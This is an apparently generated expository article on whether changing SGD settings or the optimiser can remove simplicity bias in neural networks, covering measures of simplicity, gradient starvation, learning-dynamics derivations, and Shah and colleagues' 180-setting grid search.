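# Can changing the optimiser or its settings remove simplicity bias in neural networks?

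## What simplicity bias is and how its removal would be measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to use simple predictive features over complex ones, where a feature is any property of the input that carries information about the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears: colour is enough to classify most pictures correctly but fails on polar bears, while shape requires a more complicated rule but would work for nearly all of them. A network with simplicity bias uses colour. On the synthetic data that Shah and colleagues built, the bias was extreme. The networks used only the simplest feature, and their predictions did not change when the complex features did.

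Earlier work had mostly treated the bias as a benefit, because it may explain why very large networks do well on new data instead of memorising the training data. It becomes a problem when the simple feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way of finding one. SGD may therefore be what leads to the simple solutions, and another optimiser, or SGD with other settings, might lead to different ones. This hypothesis is hard to test as it stands because researchers use both "simple" and "removed" in several senses.

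### The network, the loss and the SGD update

A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and most layers then apply a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training needs a loss, a function of the weights that is small when the outputs match the labels. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. SGD estimates the gradient of the loss on a random batch $B_t$ of examples and moves the weights $w$ a small step against it. With momentum and weight decay, one step reads

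$$g_t = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t}\nabla \ell_i(w_t) + \lambda w_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, v_{t+1}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The batch size $|B_t|$ sets how many examples go into each gradient estimate, and therefore how noisy the estimate is. Momentum $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients carries over into each step (if the gradient stayed constant, $\mu = 0.9$ would eventually make the steps ten times longer). Weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size.

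Of these four hyperparameters, only weight decay changes the objective. The term $\lambda w$ is the gradient of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, so a run with weight decay minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give 0.0001 as the default penalty coefficient for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The learning rate, batch size and momentum change the path that training takes and, where many solutions fit equally well, possibly the solution it reaches.

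### What "simple" means

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that the feature allows. One piece is enough if an input coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands along the coordinate, as in the "slab" datasets of their experiments. Other researchers define simplicity in terms of frequency, meaning how fast the output oscillates as the input changes. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, cite earlier work in which networks learned low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. In the theory of linear networks, "simple" tends to mean low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. Dragutinović, Zhang and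 Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, a study of a newer optimiser, describe gradient descent in a two-layer linear network as adding those directions one at a time, starting with the strongest.

A feature's simplicity can also be defined by the strength of its signal in the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They built inputs from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut, multiplying each by a chosen scale and adding it along its own random direction. In one experiment the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut only 85%, but the shortcut had 64 times the scale, and the networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Both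 features entered the input linearly, so counting linear pieces cannot distinguish them. In images, strength may simply be area. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, found that an image network's preference for a shape, colour or texture rose linearly with the number of pixels representing it.

These definitions can rank the same two features in opposite orders. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added a single bright pixel to each training image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pixel's position identifies the digit. The pixel is the simpler feature when simplicity is measured by linear pieces, since a classifier only needs to check the brightness at ten positions, whereas handwriting varies too much for a linear rule to classify it perfectly.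 If simplicity is measured by area, the handwritten digit is simpler because its strokes cover dozens of pixels.

Trained on such images, the ResNet of Jacobsen and colleagues made no errors on the training set and 73.80% errors once the pixel was removed, which fits the ranking by linear pieces. But when Wolff and Wolff trained on digits that differed little from their class average, the network recognised the digits and stopped responding to the pixel. Using ordinary MNIST digits and a small network, Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD favoured the digit from the start, and that this advantage faded as they made the pixel brighter. Brightening a pixel rescales one coordinate without changing the number of linear pieces, so the ranking by strength can account for the change but the ranking by linear pieces cannot.

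According to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), which proposes a network's degree of nonlinearity as a candidate, there is still no general measure that would settle such cases. Another candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) estimate it from the excess error a learner accumulates before it has seen enough data, so a simple function is one the learner picks up from few examples. This is reasonable to measure but awkward for the present question, because the estimate depends on the whole training procedure, including the optimiser, and a new optimiser could therefore change which features count as simple. It also makes the claim that networks learn simple features easily nearly true by definition. Linear pieces and signal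 strength are safer measures here because they can be calculated from the data before training.

### Three things that "removing the bias" can mean

The claim that an optimiser removes simplicity bias may mean any of three things, and each must be measured separately. It may mean that the network no longer learns simpler features first, that the trained network's predictions use the complex feature, or only that its hidden layers encode the complex feature, whether or not its predictions use it.

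The order in which a network learns can be measured by recording accuracy during training separately for each feature or group of examples. Bell and Sagun trained an 18-layer ResNet on an easy pair of classes (flowers and aquatic mammals) and a hard pair (medium-sized mammals and carnivores), in equal numbers. Training accuracy rose much faster on the easy pair but eventually reached 100% on both, while test accuracy remained lower on the hard pair. Sequential learning describes the course of training, and equal final training accuracy is weak evidence about how the network will perform on new images.

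For the final predictions, the most direct test is randomised accuracy. One shuffles a feature's values across the test examples, which removes their information about the label, and leaves everything else in place. On a balanced two-class task, accuracy falls to 50% if the network relied on that feature alone and stays the same if the network didn't use it. Shah and colleagues also report a randomised AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve), which is interpreted in the same way. Shuffling is more reliable than blanking the feature out. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) discuss images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a second picture. They point out that a network may treat a blank top half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

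Researchers can seldom shuffle a feature cleanly in photographs, so they sort the test examples into groups, usually by label and spurious feature together, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group. The core feature is the one that still predicts the label when the network is in use. A network that relies on the spurious feature does badly on groups where the spurious and core features point to different labels.

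Kirichenko and colleagues test what the hidden layers encode by discarding the last layer and fitting a new linear classifier to the outputs of the layers below, using balanced data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The new classifier's accuracy is the decoded accuracy. If it is high, the hidden layers already encoded the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can use.

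A hypothetical case shows how much these measurements can disagree. Suppose every example has a simple feature $s$ and a complex feature $c$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ half the time. It always equals $c$, and it equals $s$ in 95% of examples. Three networks each predict the label from the sign of a score. Network A has hidden units for both features. Its score is $3s + c$, and the two coefficients grew together from the first update. Network B learned $s$ first and $c$ much later, and its final score is $s + 3c$. Network C has a hidden unit for $s$ but none for $c$.

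| Measurement | A: $3s + c$ | B: $s + 3c$ | C: $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | both together | $s$, then $c$ | $s$ only |
| Ordinary accuracy | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy with $s$ shuffled | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy with $c$ shuffled | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Decoded accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Network A did not learn the features in sequence, but it is wrong on every example where the two features disagree, because $3s$ always outweighs $c$. Network B learned in strict order of simplicity and makes the best predictions of the three. Randomised accuracy and worst-group accuracy do not distinguish A from C. The difference matters in practice because refitting the last layer fixes A but not C, which has nothing a new last layer could use.

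### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two photographic datasets recur in this literature. Sagawa and colleagues assembled Waterbirds, which shows waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds that usually match the bird. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. Its 162,770 training images include 1,387 of blond men.

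With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' networks reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Reliance on the background in Waterbirds or on gender in CelebA may not explain the whole gap. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly, so they had fitted the exceptions without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones.

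On Waterbirds, the hidden layers encode the birds much better than the predictions suggest. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% after ordinary training and 91.1% after refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues, using their own version of the images, measured 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time. These networks are roughly like network A. However, they were all pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, so they may have learned to encode birds before they saw any Waterbirds image.

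Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the simple feature and a second picture below it. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but refitting still recovered high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or a garment. If the lower picture was a car or truck, decoded accuracy was high only when the simple digit sometimes predicted the wrong label. According to the analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core feature only if that feature is much less noisy than the spurious one. Otherwise, it leaves the hidden layers worse than the pretrained ones.

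The three starting figures for Waterbirds (60.0%, 68.8% and 73.8%) span almost 14 points, although all come from ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on nearly the same task. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate, Izmailov and colleagues did not tune for worst-group accuracy, and Kirichenko and colleagues generated fresh images. A gain of a few points from a new optimiser therefore means little unless the comparison holds the rest of the setup fixed.

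### Simple features that are worth keeping

None of the definitions of simplicity implies that a simple feature is spurious. Marty and colleagues built a task with coloured digits in which the digit is the reliable feature, but networks could also use an unreliable one. In one version the unreliable feature was colour, which is simple, and networks trained on little data used it. In another version it was a watermark, which is complex because using it requires memorising a bank of arbitrary patterns. In that version, networks relied on the digit at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark as the data grew. A weaker preference for simple features would help in the colour version but hurt in the watermark version, where that preference keeps networks relying on the digit.

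Whether simplicity bias helps also depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for image classification but a poor fit for tabular data, regression and some algorithmic problems. The bias can also do harm when the data contain no spurious feature. Bell and Sagun combined two equally sized pairs of classes, where knowing which pair an example belonged to gave no information about its label. Training on both pairs together still produced a wider gap in test accuracy between them than training on each alone.

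## Why gradient descent learns the simple feature first

Gradient descent learns features from strongest to weakest even in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Dragutinović and colleagues trace the solution to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, and prove it again as the baseline for their study of Muon. The solution explains why the network learns features one after another, but in it the weak feature always reaches full strength eventually. A classifier may never learn the complex feature, because of how cross-entropy weights the training examples.

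### Two features in a linear network

The network computes $\hat y = VUx$, where $U$ and $V$ are the weight matrices of the two layers. Suppose that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The correlations between inputs and targets then separate into independent directions, which play the part of features, and each has a target strength $s$ (a singular value of the correlation matrix). Suppose also that the initial weights line up with these directions. The network then learns each feature through one number per layer, $u$ and $v$, and the strength it has learned so far is $a = uv$. The squared error for the feature is $\tfrac12(s-uv)^2$. Taking small gradient steps on it amounts to following

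$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(s-a), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s-a),$$

where the time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Under these equations $u^2 - v^2$ never changes, so weights that start balanced, with $u = v$, stay balanced. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(s-a) = 2a(s-a).$$

The factor $s-a$ is the error that remains. The factor $2a$ comes from multiplying two layers: each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so a feature with tiny weights in both layers grows very slowly at first. Starting from a small value $a_0$, the learned strength grows roughly as $a_0e^{2st}$ and then levels off. The full solution, and the time at which the feature reaches half its target strength, are

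$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/a_0-1)}{2s}.$$

If one feature has $s = 4$ and another has $s = 1$, and both start at $a = 0.001$, the strong feature reaches half strength at $t = 1.04$ and the weak one at $t = 3.45$.

| Time $t$ | Strong feature (target 4) | Weak feature (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
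| 1.04 | 2.03 | 0.008 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

When one feature is four times as strong as the other, the network therefore goes through a stage where it has learned the strong feature almost completely and the weak one hardly at all. If training stops at $t = 2$, the network relies on the strong feature. By $t = 5$ it uses both, so the order of learning alone causes no lasting bias in this example.

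The learning rate $\eta$ enters these equations only through $t$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the two features reach half strength after about 104 and 345 steps. With $\eta = 0.001$, they take ten times as many, and the ratio between them is still 3.3. The size of the initial weights does affect the ratio, which rises to 3.6 if both features start at $a = 10^{-6}$ and falls to 2.4 if they start at 0.1, because a feature that starts near its target spends little time growing slowly.

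Depth matters more than either. A network with a single layer of weights has no factor $2a$, so on the same data each feature obeys $da/dt = s - a$, and both features reach half strength at $t = 0.69$. Gradient descent trains both networks, so the order in which the features are learned comes from combining gradient descent with a product of layers.

The derivation relies on uncorrelated inputs and on weights that start very small and already aligned with the features. Dragutinović and colleagues defend the alignment assumption by citing earlier work in which small weights turned towards the data's main directions early in training, before the loss had fallen much.

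### From one saddle point to the next

In the table, the loss drops steeply around $t = 1$ and then hardly moves for a while. This plateau occurs because training passes close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss still falls in some directions. If the network has fully learned the strong feature and has $u = v = 0$ for the weak one, neither of the weak feature's weights receives any gradient. Training gets near this point without reaching it, and Dragutinović and colleagues show that the escape time is proportional to $1/s$, so the plateau is longer when the next feature is weaker.

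Similar behaviour appears in simplified versions of the transformer, the architecture of most language models. Transformers combine information from different parts of the input using attention heads, in which "key" and "query" weights set how strongly one part affects another. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates earlier results for two forms of linear attention. When keys and queries have separate matrices, which multiply each other as $V$ and $U$ do, there are $2^d$ families of stationary points, one for each subset of the $d$ features. Gradient descent then moves from saddle to saddle, learning the features with the largest eigenvalues first. When a single matrix holds both sets of weights, there are only two families, one near the start and one at the solution, and the loss drops once, even though the optimiser is the same.

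Dragutinović and colleagues prove that in linear attention with several heads, gradient descent from small weights trains one head at a time while the others stay near zero. They also cite Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), who use saddle-to-saddle dynamics to explain a simplicity bias across several architectures, always assuming gradient descent. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) proves, for a reduced set of equations, that the competitive phase of training converges to one attention pattern alone if that pattern starts with at least as much overlap with the weights as every other.

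Theory for ordinary nonlinear networks is less explicit. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) shows that, while the weights are small, training approximately follows a function that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. This is enough to prove, without special assumptions about the data, that a simplicity bias exists, but it does not identify the features the network learns.

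### Linear functions first

This analysis defines simplicity as strength, and it explains little about features that need a nonlinear decision boundary. For example, if the bands in the five-band slab feature of Shah and colleagues lie symmetrically about zero, the feature has no linear correlation with the label, so its strength $s$ is zero and a linear network cannot learn it. A ReLU network can, but it must combine several hidden units to do so, and it would probably learn the linear part of a task first.

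Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested this on four two-class tasks. One used handwritten digits (0 to 4 against 5 to 9), and two used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The fourth was a synthetic task in 100 dimensions, with a label that depended on a linear term plus a sine wave. They trained with plain SGD, no weight decay and a small learning rate, which let them observe the early phase closely.

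Equal accuracy would not show that a network had learned a linear function, since two classifiers can be right on different examples. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured how much of the network's success a linear classifier explains. If $F$ is the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's and $Y$ the label, they computed

$$I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L).$$

The first term is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label. The second is the information it still gives to someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction. The linear classifier explains none of the information in the first term if the two terms are equal, and all of it if the second term is zero.

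Nakkiran and colleagues took this measurement when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. On the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the label, while an equally informative random classifier explained 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because on this task they searched for the one that best matched the network at that step. Even so, nothing guaranteed that any linear classifier would match so well.

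As training went on, the networks improved by learning nonlinear structure, but the contribution of the linear classifier stayed level, even when training continued until the networks fitted every training example. The simple function therefore remained part of a more complex one. This is good evidence for sequential learning, but it is not extreme simplicity bias, since the final networks clearly used more than the linear part. It also does not establish that SGD is responsible. The random classifier is a control for the kind of function the network learns, and the comparison would look the same if every optimiser began with linear functions.

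### Gradient starvation

In the linear network each feature had its own remaining error, $s - a$, and learning one feature left the other's error untouched. Classification with cross-entropy lacks this separation. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $z$ be the network's raw score, or logit, multiplied by the label, so that $z$ is positive when the prediction is correct. This is the example's logit margin. The loss on the example is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and the size of its gradient with respect to $z$ is

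$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}.$$

The value is 0.5 at $z = 0$ and 0.0067 at $z = 5$, about 75 times smaller. Every weight update from this example is multiplied by this value, whichever feature the weight serves. Once a simple feature has raised $z$ to 5, the example therefore provides almost no training signal for learning a complex one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the same dependence more generally: how much training on one example changes the network's output for another depends on how similar the two are and on the gap between prediction and label.

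Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the effect gradient starvation. For a two-layer ReLU network, under strong assumptions about the data and the initial weights, they found that the logit $q$ of an input $x$ in the positive class obeys

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{2\lVert x\rVert\, q}{1+e^{q}}.$$

This has the same form as the equation for the linear network, with the cross-entropy factor replacing the remaining error. Learning is faster when inputs are larger and when classes are more frequent.

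A small extension shows how an early lead becomes permanent. Suppose that two features both predict every label correctly, that the first has four times the scale of the second in the input, and that each has its own balanced pair of weights. If they contribute $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the margin, so that $z = a_1 + a_2$, then

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = \frac{8a_1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad \frac{da_2}{dt} = \frac{2a_2}{1+e^{z}}.$$

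Dividing one equation by the other removes the common factor and leaves

$$\frac{a_2}{a_2(0)} = \left(\frac{a_1}{a_1(0)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

If both contributions start at 0.001, the second has reached only 0.0084 when the first reaches 5. For the second to reach 1, the first would have to reach a billion. Since the logit grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time, no practical run would get there, even though the gradient never becomes exactly zero.

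The example is extreme because each feature has its own weights. In a fully connected linear network, a single hidden unit can take both features as input, and the weaker feature then supplies a seventeenth of the margin. How much gradient starvation suppresses a feature therefore depends on the architecture as well as the loss.

Starvation also requires a simple feature that is almost always right. Suppose it gives the wrong label in 5% of examples. A network using only this feature does best with a margin of 2.94 where the feature is right and $-2.94$ where it is wrong, which gives gradient weights of 0.05 and 0.95. A complex feature that is always right then receives an average weight of $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. This is about a fifth of its initial signal, and it stays at that level until the network learns something else. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on stacked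 images fit this account, since the hidden layers encoded cars and trucks well only when the simple digit was sometimes wrong. Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias on data where every feature predicted the label perfectly, the condition most favourable to starvation. However, a network may memorise the exceptions instead of learning the complex feature.

### The evidence for starvation

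Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a version of the claim for rare features. In their setting, every example of one class contains the first feature, only a fraction $\rho$ of them also contain the second, and the other class contains neither. Under mild assumptions about the initial weights, the second feature's contribution to the logit is at most $\rho$ times the first's. If $\rho = 0.1$ and training stops once the network classifies every training example of the class with 99.99% confidence, its confidence on an input that contains only the second feature is at most 72%, although that feature identifies the class with certainty. At $\rho = 0.5$ the limit is 99%, so a feature must be quite rare for the bound to matter. Because the theorem is about frequency, it gives no limit for two features that are always present but differ in complexity.

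They also tested the idea by brightening photographs of dogs, darkening photographs of cats, and training an ordinary deep network on the result. The network classified all the altered training and test images correctly but scored 43.2% on the original test images, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its predictions evidently depended on brightness. Only decoded accuracy could show whether its hidden layers encoded which animal was in each photograph.

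*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the term formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength when the loss is cross-entropy with weight decay. In a numerical example with two data points, one feature's strength was held at 2 while the other's was raised from 2 to 6, and the response to the unchanged feature fell as the other grew stronger.

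The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that holds for extremely wide networks whose hidden features barely change during training. With weight decay, the objective then has exactly one minimum, so every optimiser that minimises it successfully reaches the same solution. In this setting starvation is a property of the objective, although it is usually explained by some features being learned faster than others. Changing the optimiser could change which features are learned faster, but not the final solution.

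Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments used ordinary networks whose hidden features change during training. In the simplest experiment, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could pass through a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), batch normalisation (rescaling a layer's values over each batch) and switching the optimiser to Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on the logits restored it.

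The evidence comes from one small dataset and consists of decision boundaries averaged over ten runs. It still rules out random batches as the cause of the bias, because the standard runs used the full dataset at every step, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9.

### Speed and relative speed

If a setting multiplies both growth rates by the same factor, that factor cancels when one equation is divided by the other, so the relation between $a_1$ and $a_2$ stays the same. A small learning rate has this effect, even if a schedule raises or lowers it during training. Changing it should therefore affect how soon the simple feature appears, but not how much of the complex feature the network has learned by then. In the linear network, the order of learning should also stay the same.

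An optimiser can change the outcome only by changing the exponent of $1/4$, the ratio of the two relative growth rates. If both contributions grew at the same relative rate from the same start, each would supply half the margin, 2.5 out of 5. Muon's orthogonalised updates should come closer to this, because they raise all directions at the same speed in the linear network that Dragutinović and colleagues analysed.

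The relative speed at which features are learned can affect the final network only if the objective has more than one good solution. It should therefore have no effect on the final state of the very wide networks in Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem, where there is only one. The equations also assume small steps and exact gradients. A large learning rate or a small batch breaks these assumptions, and either might favour one feature over another in ways that cannot be predicted from these equations.

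## A search over 180 SGD settings that left the bias in place

Shah and colleagues tested whether other SGD settings, such as a large learning rate or a small batch, would lead networks to use complex features. They built a dataset in which the simple feature gives the right label 95% of the time and the complex features always do. They trained six networks on it with 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the best combination for each network. All six networks still used only the simple feature.

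### Linear features, slabs and stacked images

Each example in the synthetic datasets is a list of coordinates, and each coordinate is a separate feature. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero classifies them all. In a $k$-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in $k$ bands, and a classifier needs $k-1$ linear pieces. A seven-slab coordinate has seven bands of width 0.11 with gaps of 0.2 between them. The gap between the classes in the linear coordinate is also 0.2, so each kind of feature has the same margin on its own. The margin grows with the square root of the number of features used, so a classifier that combined all the features would have a much larger margin than one that used a single feature.

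The datasets have 50 coordinates by default. Shah and colleagues randomly rotate the data before training, so each number the network receives is a mixture of all 50.

Their first experiments used one linear coordinate and 49 five-slabs, each of which perfectly predicted the label. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all had a randomised AUC of about 0.50 when the linear coordinate was shuffled and 1.00 when all the slabs were shuffled. Shuffling the slabs also left the distribution of the networks' logits unchanged, so the networks were no less confident. The result was the same with 249 slabs and a network of 2,000 hidden units. It also held with one five-slab and 49 seven-slabs, so the bias is not limited to favouring linear features over nonlinear ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, the networks learned the others and reached 100% accuracy.

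The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). Shuffling the photographs left every network's AUC at 1.00, but shuffling the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.54, including on two further datasets with other digits and objects. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so they were not too hard to learn.

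In most of these datasets, however, the simple feature alone predicts every label, so a network that ignores the complex features loses no accuracy on the training data or on new data of the same kind. The experiments show a strong preference between solutions that fit equally well, but not whether a network would still rely only on the simple feature if doing so lowered its accuracy. The noisy dataset in the grid search was designed to test this.

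### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that extreme simplicity bias occurs in a simplified case. One coordinate of the input equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. A second, the three-slab coordinate, is 0 for negative examples and randomly $+1$ or $-1$ for positive ones. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units. Training starts from very small random weights in the first layer and leaves the second-layer weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$, where $z$ is the logit margin. Its gradient has constant size until $z$ reaches 1 and is zero after that.

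The theorem states that after a constant number of large-batch steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly and has learned only the linear coordinate. The weights on that coordinate have size close to $2/\sqrt{k}$, while those on the slab are smaller by a factor of at least about $\sqrt{d}$ and have hardly changed from their initial values.

In the proof, while the hinge loss is active, the gradient from every example that activates a hidden unit pushes the unit's linear weight in the same direction. The linear weight changes by about $\eta v/2$ per step, where $v$ is the second-layer weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. On the slab coordinate, positive examples at $+1$ and at $-1$ push in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The remainder is proportional to the slab weight, which is tiny. The proof's upper bound on the slab weight grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta/4$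 per step. After about $4/\eta$ steps, the linear weight has reached $2v$, the margin is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero. By then, the bound on the slab weight has grown by less than a factor of $e \approx 2.7$.

This is a form of gradient starvation in which the loss reaches exactly zero instead of only approaching it. Unlike a linear network, a ReLU network can learn the slab. But the slab weight starts small and at first grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the network brings the loss to zero using the linear coordinate before the slab weight has grown much.

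The proof in Shah and colleagues' paper needs $d > \exp((8c/\eta)^2)$, where $c$ is a constant of about 10, according to the meta-review published by NeurIPS. Even with a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, which the meta-review calls unrealistically large, $d$ would have to exceed $e^{6400}$, a number with about 2,780 digits. The theorem's statement includes this condition only indirectly, by requiring a learning rate of at least the order of $1/\sqrt{\log d}$. The theorem therefore does not cover the 50-dimensional experiments.

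A later theorem by Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, removes some of these restrictions. It allows any number of nonlinear features with a wide choice of distributions, as long as the features are independent of each other within each class. It uses cross-entropy and describes the end of training instead of the first few steps. In the limit of infinite width, if training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network depends only on the linear coordinate.

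Morwani and colleagues' proof also changes the explanation for the bias. Shah and colleagues describe simplicity bias as reducing the margin, because a boundary that used both features would lie further from the examples. Morwani and colleagues build on an earlier result that such a network converges to a maximum-margin classifier, but that margin is the smallest logit margin the network achieves with weights of a fixed total size. A linear feature needs few hidden units, so it can be the best use of limited weights even when the boundary passes close to the inputs. On this account, the network maximises a margin, but not the one that protects against small changes to the input.

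Morwani and colleagues assume that the two classes are at least 2 apart in the linear feature but at most 1 apart in each nonlinear coordinate, which gives the linear feature an advantage. The gaps are equal in Shah and colleagues' noiseless slab datasets, so this theorem doesn't cover those experiments either.

### The grid search

For the grid search, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate noisy. In 90% of examples it worked as before. In the other 10% it lay between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, so the best threshold on this coordinate got half of these wrong and had 95% accuracy overall. The other 49 coordinates were seven-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The training set had 40,000 examples.

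The networks had one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. For each network, the search covered every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Number of values | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | three | none, 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Batch size | four | 4, 16, 64 and 256 |
| Learning rate | five | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Weight decay | three | none, 0.00005 and 0.0005 |

This gives 180 combinations per network and 1,080 in all. Each run lasted up to 10 million updates, or 1,000 passes through the data at batch size 4 and 64,000 at batch size 256. A run ended early if the training loss diverged or fell below 0.01. Shah and colleagues then chose the combination with the best accuracy on validation data, which was held out from training.

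| Hidden layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Slabs shuffled | Linear shuffled | Selected learning rate | Selected batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 49.8% | 0.3 | 16 |
| 1 × 200 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 49.8% | 0.1 | 256 |
| 1 × 300 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 94.6% | 49.7% | 0.01 | 16 |
| 2 × 100 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 49.8% | 0.3 | 64 |
| 2 × 200 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 49.7% | 0.1 | 64 |
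| 2 × 300 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 49.8% | 1.0 | 256 |

Test accuracy stayed near the 95% that the linear coordinate allows. It fell to chance when that coordinate was shuffled, although the label could still be predicted correctly from any of the 49 slabs. Shuffling the slabs made almost no difference. Training accuracy was higher than any threshold on the linear coordinate can reach because the networks had memorised most of the ambiguous examples.

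As a control, Shah and colleagues trained the same networks on slabs alone, with a learning rate of 0.3, a batch size of 256, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, and obtained about 100% test accuracy. This combination is one of the 180 in the grid, so the networks could learn the slabs with at least one of the settings searched. They did not learn them with that setting when the noisy linear coordinate was present.

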